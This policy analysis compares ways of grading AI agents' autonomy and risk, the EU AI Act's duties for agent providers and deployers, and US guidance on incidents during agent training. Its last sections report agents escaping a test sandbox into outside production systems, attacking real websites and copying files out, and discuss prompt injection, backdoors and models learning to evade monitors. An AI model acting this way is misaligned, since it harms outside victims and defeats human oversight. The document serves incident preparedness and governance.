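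Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the dimensions to four systems. The two language models are now old, but the profiles still show how the dimensions can diverge:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

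AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. A self-driving car is less general than language models such as Claude, yet it can injure people. An organisation that applied its strictest precautions only to general-purpose systems would overlook the car.

The efficacy scale is harder to apply to office software, because an agent that transfers money without approval does not act in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can also act more directly through other software. They describe the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement. None of their four dimensions covers the sensitivity of the data an agent can read, which is one of IMDA's factors.

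Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions and collect tests for each, which makes their survey more useful for finding evidence than for setting a grade:

- **Environmental interaction** is how well a system perceives, understands and changes its surroundings. Testers can count how often it chooses the right tool and fills in the right details, or see whether it still succeeds when a tool stops responding.
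- **Learning and adaptation** is the ability to improve and to adjust to new conditions. Evidence includes how often an agent repeats the same actions without progress, and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to work without outside guidance. One measure is how often a supervisor has to step in.
- **Goal-directed behaviour** is the ability to form, understand and pursue objectives. A tester might try to distract the agent or redirect it and see whether it keeps to its goal.
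- **Temporal coherence** is consistency across memory, context and intent over time. A relevant test, which Lassiter and Bent list under adaptation, checks whether an agent correctly uses information from earlier steps, such as an email address it has just looked up.

Many of these tests measure competence, which can reduce some risks and increase others. An agent that chooses its tools well is less likely to cause an accident, but it may be more useful to a criminal.

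The survey includes one direct measure of risk, from Rabanser and colleagues. It multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 2% of its tasks scores 0.02 (0.02 × 1), the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 8% of its tasks (0.08 × 0.25). Few organisations would want to treat the two alike if the first deletes customer records and the second formats reports incorrectly. The score also depends on how well another language model judges whether each task contains a violation.

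### How Dayos graded its IT requests

According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the automation company Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days, which saves it $121,000 a year in licence costs. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent may do with each type of ticket.

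Tier 1 contains 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and questions about the status of a request. A mistake here would do little harm, and Dayos considers every action reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket accepts or rejects it, and the agent adjusts until it can close the ticket. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection of the agent's decisions biweekly.

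Tier 2, with 30% of tickets, covers problems such as a failed connection between two programs. The agent checks the logs, looks for the cause and writes up a proposed repair, but an engineer must approve the repair before the agent carries it out. Tier 3 covers the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings, permissions or software that is already in use. The agent does not handle these tickets, although Dayos may reconsider this for some of them as safeguards improve.

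Dayos graded actions, whereas most of the scales above grade agents, so the same agent can close a password ticket alone but have no part in a security change. In another of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD grades its agents on five levels, based on factors such as permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects.

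Grading by action suits a system that does many different jobs, but it depends on sorting each action correctly. The Dayos agent judges how urgent and complex each new ticket is, so a request it misreads could receive less supervision than Dayos intended. The categories may also overlap, since granting an "access request" in Tier 1 can involve the kind of permission change that belongs in Tier 3. Even a password reset is not fully reversible, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a later reset will not recover the files the impostor has copied.

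The audits are also limited because they rely partly on a record of the agent's reasoning, and IMDA itself warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The case study is Dayos's own account, and Dayos sells the platform on which it built the agent. The case study gives no error rates, audit results or number of misclassified tickets, so it shows how a company can use grades to set permissions but not whether the grades were right.

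### Whether the grades are reliable

Osmond and Jego reject levels of autonomy because they see the loop that a developer adds around the model as the decisive change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept levels but describe similar jumps, which they call "phase shifts". Adding tools, memory or better reasoning to the same model can suddenly change its profile.

These jumps are a good reason not to treat levels as quantities that can be averaged, since the step from level 4 to level 5 may matter far more than the step from 1 to 2. The levels are still useful for ranking agents. An organisation could first check which systems have a loop, then grade those by their permissions and by how often a person can intervene.

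Even a correctly assigned autonomy level may be a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues note that some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money without help as a sign of higher risk. An agent that needs one click of approval would not meet that test, though it would pose similar risks to an agent that needs none.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework developed at Singapore's government technology agency, criticises a related proposal to add controls whenever an agent crosses a threshold on a dimension such as autonomy. It argues that such dimensions are hard to quantify and the thresholds hard to set. Instead, it lists what a system can do, such as run code or make payments, and attaches risks and controls to each capability. A list of capabilities is easier to check than an autonomy score,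 but the framework also recommends additional controls for high-risk systems, so someone still has to decide which systems are high-risk.

The person who assigns an agent's level often works for the company that built it. In the tool from Liu and colleagues, users choose the autonomy level, and choosing a low level can mean fewer precautions. The European think tank interface argues that responsibility should shift from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, as it does for self-driving vehicles in the UK. The proposal is reasonable because users have less control over such agents, but it would also give developers another reason to claim that their agents are at a low level.

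Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" issued by an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it never exceeds a certain level of autonomy, and the outside body would run its own private tests before certifying it. This would make it harder for developers to understate an agent's autonomy, although a company that depends on their fees might hesitate to fail them. The scheme would also need a better test than the assisted evaluation.

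A certificate could also become outdated quickly. If the software agent that reads any file gained permission to change files, it would move to another part of IMDA's table even if its model stayed the same. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, adding a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, with a faster procedure for minor updates. IMDA similarly recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes require a new review.

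The people who approved an agent never hear about some changes. In Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, a user's approval to run a command can remain valid for a whole project. The agent then asks for approval less often than it did at first, although the system can require fresh approval if a command looks suspicious. Permissions can also outlast the need for them, a problem that *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes in health care organisations.

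Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reappraising each deployment regularly, but an agent that gained access to a payment system the day after a review could keep an outdated grade for months. Reviewing every new tool would catch that change but miss others, because one tool can allow many actions. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a connection to the code-hosting service GitHub, which lets an agent read proposed changes to a program and make its own. If an agent that had only been reading code received permission to change it, a grade based on the tool's name would stay the same.

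## Agents built on general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bases its strictest requirements mainly on what a system is for, and does not grade agents by their autonomy or permissions. An agent that ranks job applicants must therefore meet far more of these requirements than one that summarises meetings, even if both run on the same model and have the same autonomy and permissions. The Act does not define an agent, but several of its general rules still apply to agents.

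### How the Act reaches agents

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that an agent meets every part of this definition. An agent has some autonomy even if it asks for approval before each action. An agent that builds up memories adapts after deployment, and one that sends emails or edits records influences a virtual environment. The definition probably excludes the trading program from the earlier comparison, because that program follows rules people wrote and infers nothing.

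Nannini and colleagues consider an agent to be a system, not a model. The law therefore applies separately to the LLM and to the agent built on it, and different companies may be responsible for each. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states more cautiously that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission avoids a firmer statement because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. The difference has little practical effect, since the duties depend on whether something is a model or a system, not on whether it is called an agent.

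Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties under Chapter V of the Act. They must write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. These duties are the same whether those companies build agents or translation software.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing this risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, test how they respond to attacks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive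 in whether it is designated. The provider of a model below the computation threshold could therefore take on these additional duties because of what agents can do with the model.

Of the AI systems the Act covers, those it classifies as high-risk must meet the most requirements. Some are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to tell whether a system belongs in either group. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

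Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human approval step does not change that purpose, so the European Commission holds that the step does not by itself affect the classification. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. IMDA, by contrast, treats a human approval step as lowering an agent's risk.

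A provider can claim an exemption if its system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

The Act's prohibitions also apply to agents outside the high-risk class. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. If a system interacts with people, its provider must also design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The transparency guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July mention agents as well as chatbots, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

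### A recruitment agent, from model to employer

Suppose a software company buys access to an LLM, connects it to an applicant database, email and a calendar, and sells the result to employers as a recruitment agent. The agent reads CVs, ranks the applicants, writes to them and books interviews.

The model developer has the same duties towards this company as towards any other customer, and does not become the provider of the recruitment agent just because the agent runs on its model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the company must obtain the model's documentation and take the model's known limitations into account. If the documentation reported weaker results in Polish, for example, the company would need to check how the agent ranks applicants who write in Polish.

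Connecting the model to tools does not make the company a model provider either. Retraining the model could, but Commission guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the original training computation, which few software companies would approach. Nannini and colleagues note that the threshold is not binding and that critics find it both too broad and too narrow.

However, the company is the provider of a high-risk AI system. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. The Commission classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they rely on its rankings as a primary input.

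Before selling the agent, the company must therefore manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and test its accuracy and security. It must build in logging and human oversight and write instructions for employers. It must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the agent against the Act's requirements. The company can do this assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, currently lists biometric systems as the only Annex III systems for outside assessment bodies.

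Some of these duties are harder to meet for an agent than for a program that only scores CVs. The logs need to cover what the agent did in the database, the mailbox and the calendar. Human oversight also has to let a person stop a mistaken rejection email before the agent sends it.

The company could not avoid the duties by dividing the work among several agents. On its own, an agent that schedules interviews would qualify for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task, and one that organises CVs in a searchable database may also qualify. But if they work with an agent that ranks applicants, the European Commission would assess all of them as one high-risk system. It explicitly applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Only parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can still be exempt.

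The classification also depends on who the agent works for. If the company sold job-seekers similar software to rank vacancies, the Commission would place it outside point 4(a), because the job-seeker controls it and only the job-seeker sees the results.

An employer that uses the recruitment agent is its deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the company's instructions, monitor the agent, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The employer must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The company must make human oversight possible, and the employer must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the agent. If the employer let the agent reject applicants without a human decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would also apply.

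| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright compliance, summary of training data; further duties if the model has systemic risk |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, quality management, conformity assessment, disclosure that applicants are dealing with AI |
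| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Use according to instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, reporting serious incidents, informing applicants |

### The same software sold as a general-purpose agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, including recruitment, coding, finance and personal assistance. They find that the rules for each depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside its own software and the people whose rights it affects. An agent's internal design matters much less, since most agents combine an LLM with tools in a similar way. For example, the provider of an agent that processes invoices might have no duties under the Act's high-risk rules, but it would if it also offered the agent for assessing people's creditworthiness.

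An agent offered for every kind of task does not fit this method easily, because its provider can't know what customers will do with it. Suppose the software company removes the word "recruitment" from its website and sells the same product as an agent for any office task, and an employer then uses it to rank 200 applicants.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on how the company presents it. If the company describes the agent as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the agent's intended purpose includes them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The company would remain the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer using the agent for hiring would remain its deployer. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring would not change this if the company's advertising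 showed it sorting CVs.

If the company clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the employer could become the provider. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The company normally has to help, but Article 25(2) releases it from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then lack much of the information it needs to comply.

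It is also unclear what counts as changing the agent's purpose. An employer that connects the agent to its applicant database and has it rank every candidate has probably done so. The case is less clear for a manager who once pastes in five CVs and asks which looks best, because that might be a single misuse of the product. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Nannini and colleagues advise platform companies either to rule out high-risk uses through both contracts and technical limits, or to build for the strictest requirements they can foresee. Technical limits are harder to impose on computer-use agents. Even if a company refuses to connect such an agent to recruitment software, the agent can open the software in a browser and read a CV like any other document.

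The Commission's draft would stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by describing their products vaguely. But it could also make many general-purpose agents high-risk, including those that customers use mainly to write emails. This is in tension with the Commission's own description of the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. If the final guidelines keep this reading, many providers will probably exclude hiring, credit and similar uses, and employers will have to read those exclusions carefully.

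### Whether fixed purposes and roles suit agents

The Act relies on a system's intended purpose, which describes what the system is for and leaves open how it does it. A recruitment agent is recruiting whether it checks its email before or after reading the CVs. Osmond and Jego consider this reliance a basic flaw, because developers cannot foresee an agent's every step. But the Act does not expect a provider to do that, and instead requires an assessment of the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer can foresee that an agent with access to email might write to the wrong applicant, even if the developer cannot predict when or why.

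Osmond and Jego also argue that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when companies assemble agents from parts. In their example, a deployer takes an LLM that anyone can download, adds a loop with the LangChain software framework and gives the result access to a live database. The Act's definitions cover this case better than Osmond and Jego suggest. The company has developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. The model developer keeps its duties for the model.

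Under Article 25, anyone who starts from a finished product takes on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union's amendments made breaches of this requirement, and of the duty to help a new provider, punishable by fines. Free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt from the agreement requirement, and this exemption would cover the open-source version of LangChain.

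These rules work less well when nobody chose the new purpose. A manager might ask a general office agent to clear a backlog, and the agent might assign the work according to how quickly each employee finished earlier tasks. Annex III covers AI intended to allocate work on the basis of individual behaviour, but here neither the vendor nor the manager intended that. Whether Annex III applies could depend on how broadly the vendor described the agent, although the effect on the employees would be the same.

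Nannini and colleagues suggest checking each action as the agent proposes it. Each type of action would be labelled with the laws and risks that apply to it. The system would combine these labels with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how closely a person should supervise. If the labels were right, an agent that began allocating work based on individual behaviour would trigger a review, even if nobody had planned for it to do so. Like Dayos's tiers for IT requests, this approach depends on the system recognising each action correctly.

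An agent's behaviour can also drift as it accumulates memories and adapts to feedback. A provider may have planned for some of this, but it is hard to tell when the change becomes a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

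Osmond and Jego have better support for their claim that the Act does not settle who is liable for what such a combined system does. The Act mainly assigns compliance duties. Whether a rejected applicant can claim compensation, and from whom, depends largely on other laws.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act states the duties of model providers only briefly. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how providers can meet them. Its passages on agents are in the safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk.

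The European Commission lists several parts of the code that cover autonomous capabilities and agentic use. The possible sources of systemic risk in the code include access to tools, a low level of human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. Under the code, providers should test a model with tools and surrounding software similar to those it will be used with. The code's examples of safeguards include ways to help many agents operate safely together, such as identifying models and monitoring incidents.

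The code also covers how a model provider organises its staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk from general-purpose AI (GPAI). Providers have to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. If tests showed that a model misused its tools, for example, it should already be clear who has to deal with the problem.

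None of this applies to the company that sells the recruitment agent unless it also provides its own model. The code also has limited legal effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, only harmonised standards can give providers a presumption that they comply with the Act. These are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

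### Draft European standards for high-risk systems

The Commission did request standards for high-risk systems, in May 2023, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Nannini and colleagues describe seven main drafts as they stood in January 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Connects the other standards; includes monitoring and incident reporting after sale |
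| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Treats autonomy as a characteristic that affects risk |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Covers systems that take several steps alone |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Covers performance tests and resistance to attacks |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Covers access and permissions, including for systems that use tools |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Covers data for training, validation and testing |
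| prEN 18283 | Bias | Covers tests for bias and ways to reduce it |

Most of these drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues largely infer what each standard would have to contain from the Act's requirements. Their analysis is therefore better evidence of what agents need than of what the final texts will say. They do report two details from the cybersecurity draft, which lists open-ended code execution as a risk and gives the example of an email agent that needs access to read messages but not to send or delete them.

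They also want the limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the generative model. In the recruitment example, the database software would have to stop the agent from deleting applications.

Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to depend heavily on one another, so a provider that follows only one will probably not meet the Act's requirements. They also doubt that the cybersecurity draft reflects the latest research on attacks against agents, some of which appeared after the drafting. They quote The Future Society, a research organisation, which expects the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

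CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published the quality management standard in October 2026 and that the others were still in development. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Some companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Nannini and colleagues consider it an unsuitable substitute for the European quality management standard.

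### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The missing standards were one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency towards users; enforcement begins |
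| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content in systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

For now, the company in the example must follow the prohibitions and tell applicants when they are dealing with AI. Its high-risk duties and the employer's do not start until December 2027. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so its rules on changes of purpose and on suppliers do not apply yet either. Those rules answer part of Osmond and Jego's objection.

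Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office and national authorities have enforced the AI Act rules that already apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Which authority is responsible depends partly on who built the model. The AI Office supervises model providers and, with some exceptions, systems that run on a model from the same provider. A national authority would normally supervise the recruitment agent, because the company bought its model from another developer. If the model developer launched its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would generally supervise it, so two competing products could have different supervisors.

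The European Union's amendments also exempt systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a type of product, not just individual copies. If the company sold its first recruitment agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant redesign would end the exemption, but the amendments do not specify whether replacing the agent's LLM with a newer one would count.

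## US guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents

The EU AI Act mainly regulates agents that a provider sells or puts into service, but an agent can also cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, covers such incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The guide uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI.

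In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated cyber security test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded this behaviour.

According to ExecutiveGov, the guide also grew out of a workshop NIST held in May and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to include AI in its advice on responding to incidents.

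### Which agents the guide covers

NIST, NSA and CISA write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. CISA focuses more specifically on "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them.

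The agent's capability, the length of its tasks and the degree of supervision therefore determine who should use the guide, whatever field the agent works in. If a developer lets an unreleased agent work for three days without review, the practices are relevant whether the agent is repairing hospital billing software or doing general office work.

The agent's internal design also matters little. The three agencies define an agent as a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and autonomously carries out actions towards a specified goal. They add that an agent "typically" has at least one generative model, with software that gives it tools, and may contain several sub-agents. A single coding agent and a supervisor with ten specialists can both meet this definition, so the dispute over whether "agentic" requires more than one agent does not matter here.

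Most of the office agents described so far fall outside the guide's main audience. The Dayos password-reset agent does because it is a finished product with short tasks. The recruitment agent probably does too, although the developer of its underlying model might have needed the guide while testing that model. The agencies write that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but only those using equally capable agents for similar tasks.

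The guidance describes its audience without numerical thresholds, whereas the EU AI Act uses one for its presumption of systemic risk. A company could argue that its agent is not "highly capable", or that an engineer who looks at the logs once a day provides more than "limited" supervision. This vagueness does little harm while the practices are voluntary, but it would matter more if courts began to use them as a benchmark, as the lawyer Frances Green expects.

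### The ten practices

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity |
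| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of this guidance would suit any computer system. NIST, NSA and CISA base the practices on NIST's existing cyber security framework and its advice on incident response. The technical controls include logging and restricted permissions, which other bodies recommend for agents of every type.

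One recommendation, which Green describes in the National Law Review as "training-safe recovery", is specific to AI. It says that after an incident during training, the developer should resume in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Training adjusts a model to produce outputs that score well, so if the developer penalised only the violations that a monitor caught, the model could learn to commit violations that the monitor misses.

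### What counts as a control incident

The guide's central term is "SI control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA define it as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. They can be explicit or implicit, so an operator does not need a written rule against every possible action.

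An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Green explains that this excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a deliberately planted backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. She distinguishes control incidents, which the AI system causes, from ordinary cyber security incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions.

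According to the National Law Review, the agencies' examples of control incidents also include actions other than hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders without permission or moving physical equipment without authorisation. The agencies use the term "near-miss" for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

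The following classifications apply these definitions to five invented events:

| Event during a test | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a large payment that its task does not allow | Control incident | Nobody directed it, and it exceeds the scope of the task |
| An agent attempts the same payment, but the bank's software refuses it | Probably a near-miss | The limit held, but the risk was real |
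| An agent emails a confidential file because a web page contained a hidden instruction | Not a control incident | An adversary directed the action |
| An intruder steals the agent's password and uses it personally | Not a control incident | The agent took no action |
| An agent adds up a column of figures incorrectly | Not a control incident | The mistake broke no limit |

The exclusion separates incidents that need different responses. If an agent exceeded its task without outside influence, the cause may lie in its training, and other copies of the model may do the same. If an attacker directed it, the company needs to find the attacker and block the route the attacker used. The two problems overlap, though, because a model that obeys one hidden instruction will probably obey others, and so will its copies.

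It can also be hard to tell whether an operator's instructions covered what an agent did. SC Media describes a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. The tester told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, and the fictional name of its target matched a real website. The model then attacked the real site as though it were part of the exercise. It was following its instructions as written, but nobody had meant it to attack an outsider. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, which suggests that a tester's mistake doesn't automatically exclude an event from the definition. It is still debatable whether this attack counts as "uninstructed".

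### A file copied at two in the morning

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased coding agent over a weekend. The agent has 48 hours to make a data-processing program run faster, and nobody reviews its steps. At 2 a.m. on Sunday, a monitor reports that the agent has copied a confidential file to a storage account outside the company, which its task did not allow.

The staff on call can see which account the agent used, what permissions it had and which commands it sent. They do not know why it copied the file, and four explanations fit what they can see:

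- The test computer was full, and the agent used outside storage without anyone directing it to. This would be a control incident.
- One of the several hundred web pages the agent had read contained a hidden instruction. This would not be a control incident.
- Someone had tampered with the model before the test so that it would send out files. This would not be a control incident either.
- An engineer had told the agent to "keep a backup somewhere safe". The classification would be unclear, because the operator gave an instruction but did not mean an outside account.

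The agent's written reasoning mentions a backup, which fits the first and last explanations. But that reasoning may be wrong, and a hidden instruction could also have used the word "backup". Staff might need days to search the web pages and test the model.

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Staff can observe all of these without knowing the cause. They can therefore immediately stop the agent, cancel its access to the storage account, preserve the evidence and pause similar agents, whichever explanation turns out to be right.

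The cause matters when the company wants to restart the test. The company would need better protection against outside text if a hidden instruction had led the agent to use outside storage, but a closer look at the agent's training if there had been no such instruction. The cause also affects reporting, because the agencies ask companies to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses. A company might rather blame an unknown attacker than admit that its model had exceeded its limits, and it would hold most of the evidence. The agencies recommend independent external auditors, who could check such a claim if the company gave them full access.

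The agent's behaviour may also have more than one cause. If the hidden instruction was to copy one file and the agent copied forty, an adversary directed only the first copy. The definition of "uninstructed" refers to individual actions, so the other 39 copies could still be a control incident.

### Whether responders can apply the exclusion in time

An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that the exclusion is hard to apply. BeyondTrust sponsored the article, which appeared on the technology site BleepingComputer and is summarised by Lebanon24. The expert says that an agent's intent is usually unknown at the time of an incident, but investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. The expert therefore recommends that they first ask whose credentials the agent used, rather than why it acted.

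BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its products manage identities and credentials, but people who do not sell such products share the underlying doubt. NIST's workshop in May drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions.

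The amount of activity makes the search harder. In BeyondTrust's research, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, or roughly ten per request. An agent working alone for a weekend could issue far more commands for a single request.

The criticism is therefore right about classification but applies less to the emergency response. In the weekend test, staff could follow both BeyondTrust's advice and the agencies' shutdown practices, because neither depends on the cause. They could record the event as a suspected control incident and change the label later. The agencies also recommend keeping the records needed for a later decision, including actions the system refused to carry out. Green warns that companies will have to reconcile keeping such records with their duties to limit the data they hold.

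### What outside victims can expect

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes a different complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), arguing that the guide leaves victims dangerously exposed. He has a commercial interest, because organisations that expect little help from AI developers have more reason to pay for their own protection.

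Under Practice 8 of the guide, as Green describes it, an organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. It should also give their response teams timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. If the agent in the weekend test had reached the storage account through another firm's server, the developer would be expected to tell that firm as well as the storage company.

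Parnes's criticism is stronger for victims who have heard nothing. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber security test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. According to SC Media, two of the affected organisations it contacted had noticed nothing before then. They depended on Anthropic to discover the problem, identify them and get in touch. The guide recommends that AI developers do this, but it is voluntary and so gives victims no right to be told.

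Some victims also have to act before the damage stops. The BeyondTrust article cites OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for AI providers had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, usually at the request of the account holder, who may not know about the leak. A developer could therefore shut down its agent within minutes and still leave someone else's key in use.

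Participants in NIST's workshop discussed stronger contract terms on incident notification. These could help a developer's customers and suppliers, but not an outside company whose website an agent attacks, because that company has no contract with the developer. Legislation could help if it covered such companies. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but The Vanguard USA's coverage of the bill does not mention any duty to inform victims.

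### NIST's plans for other AI incidents

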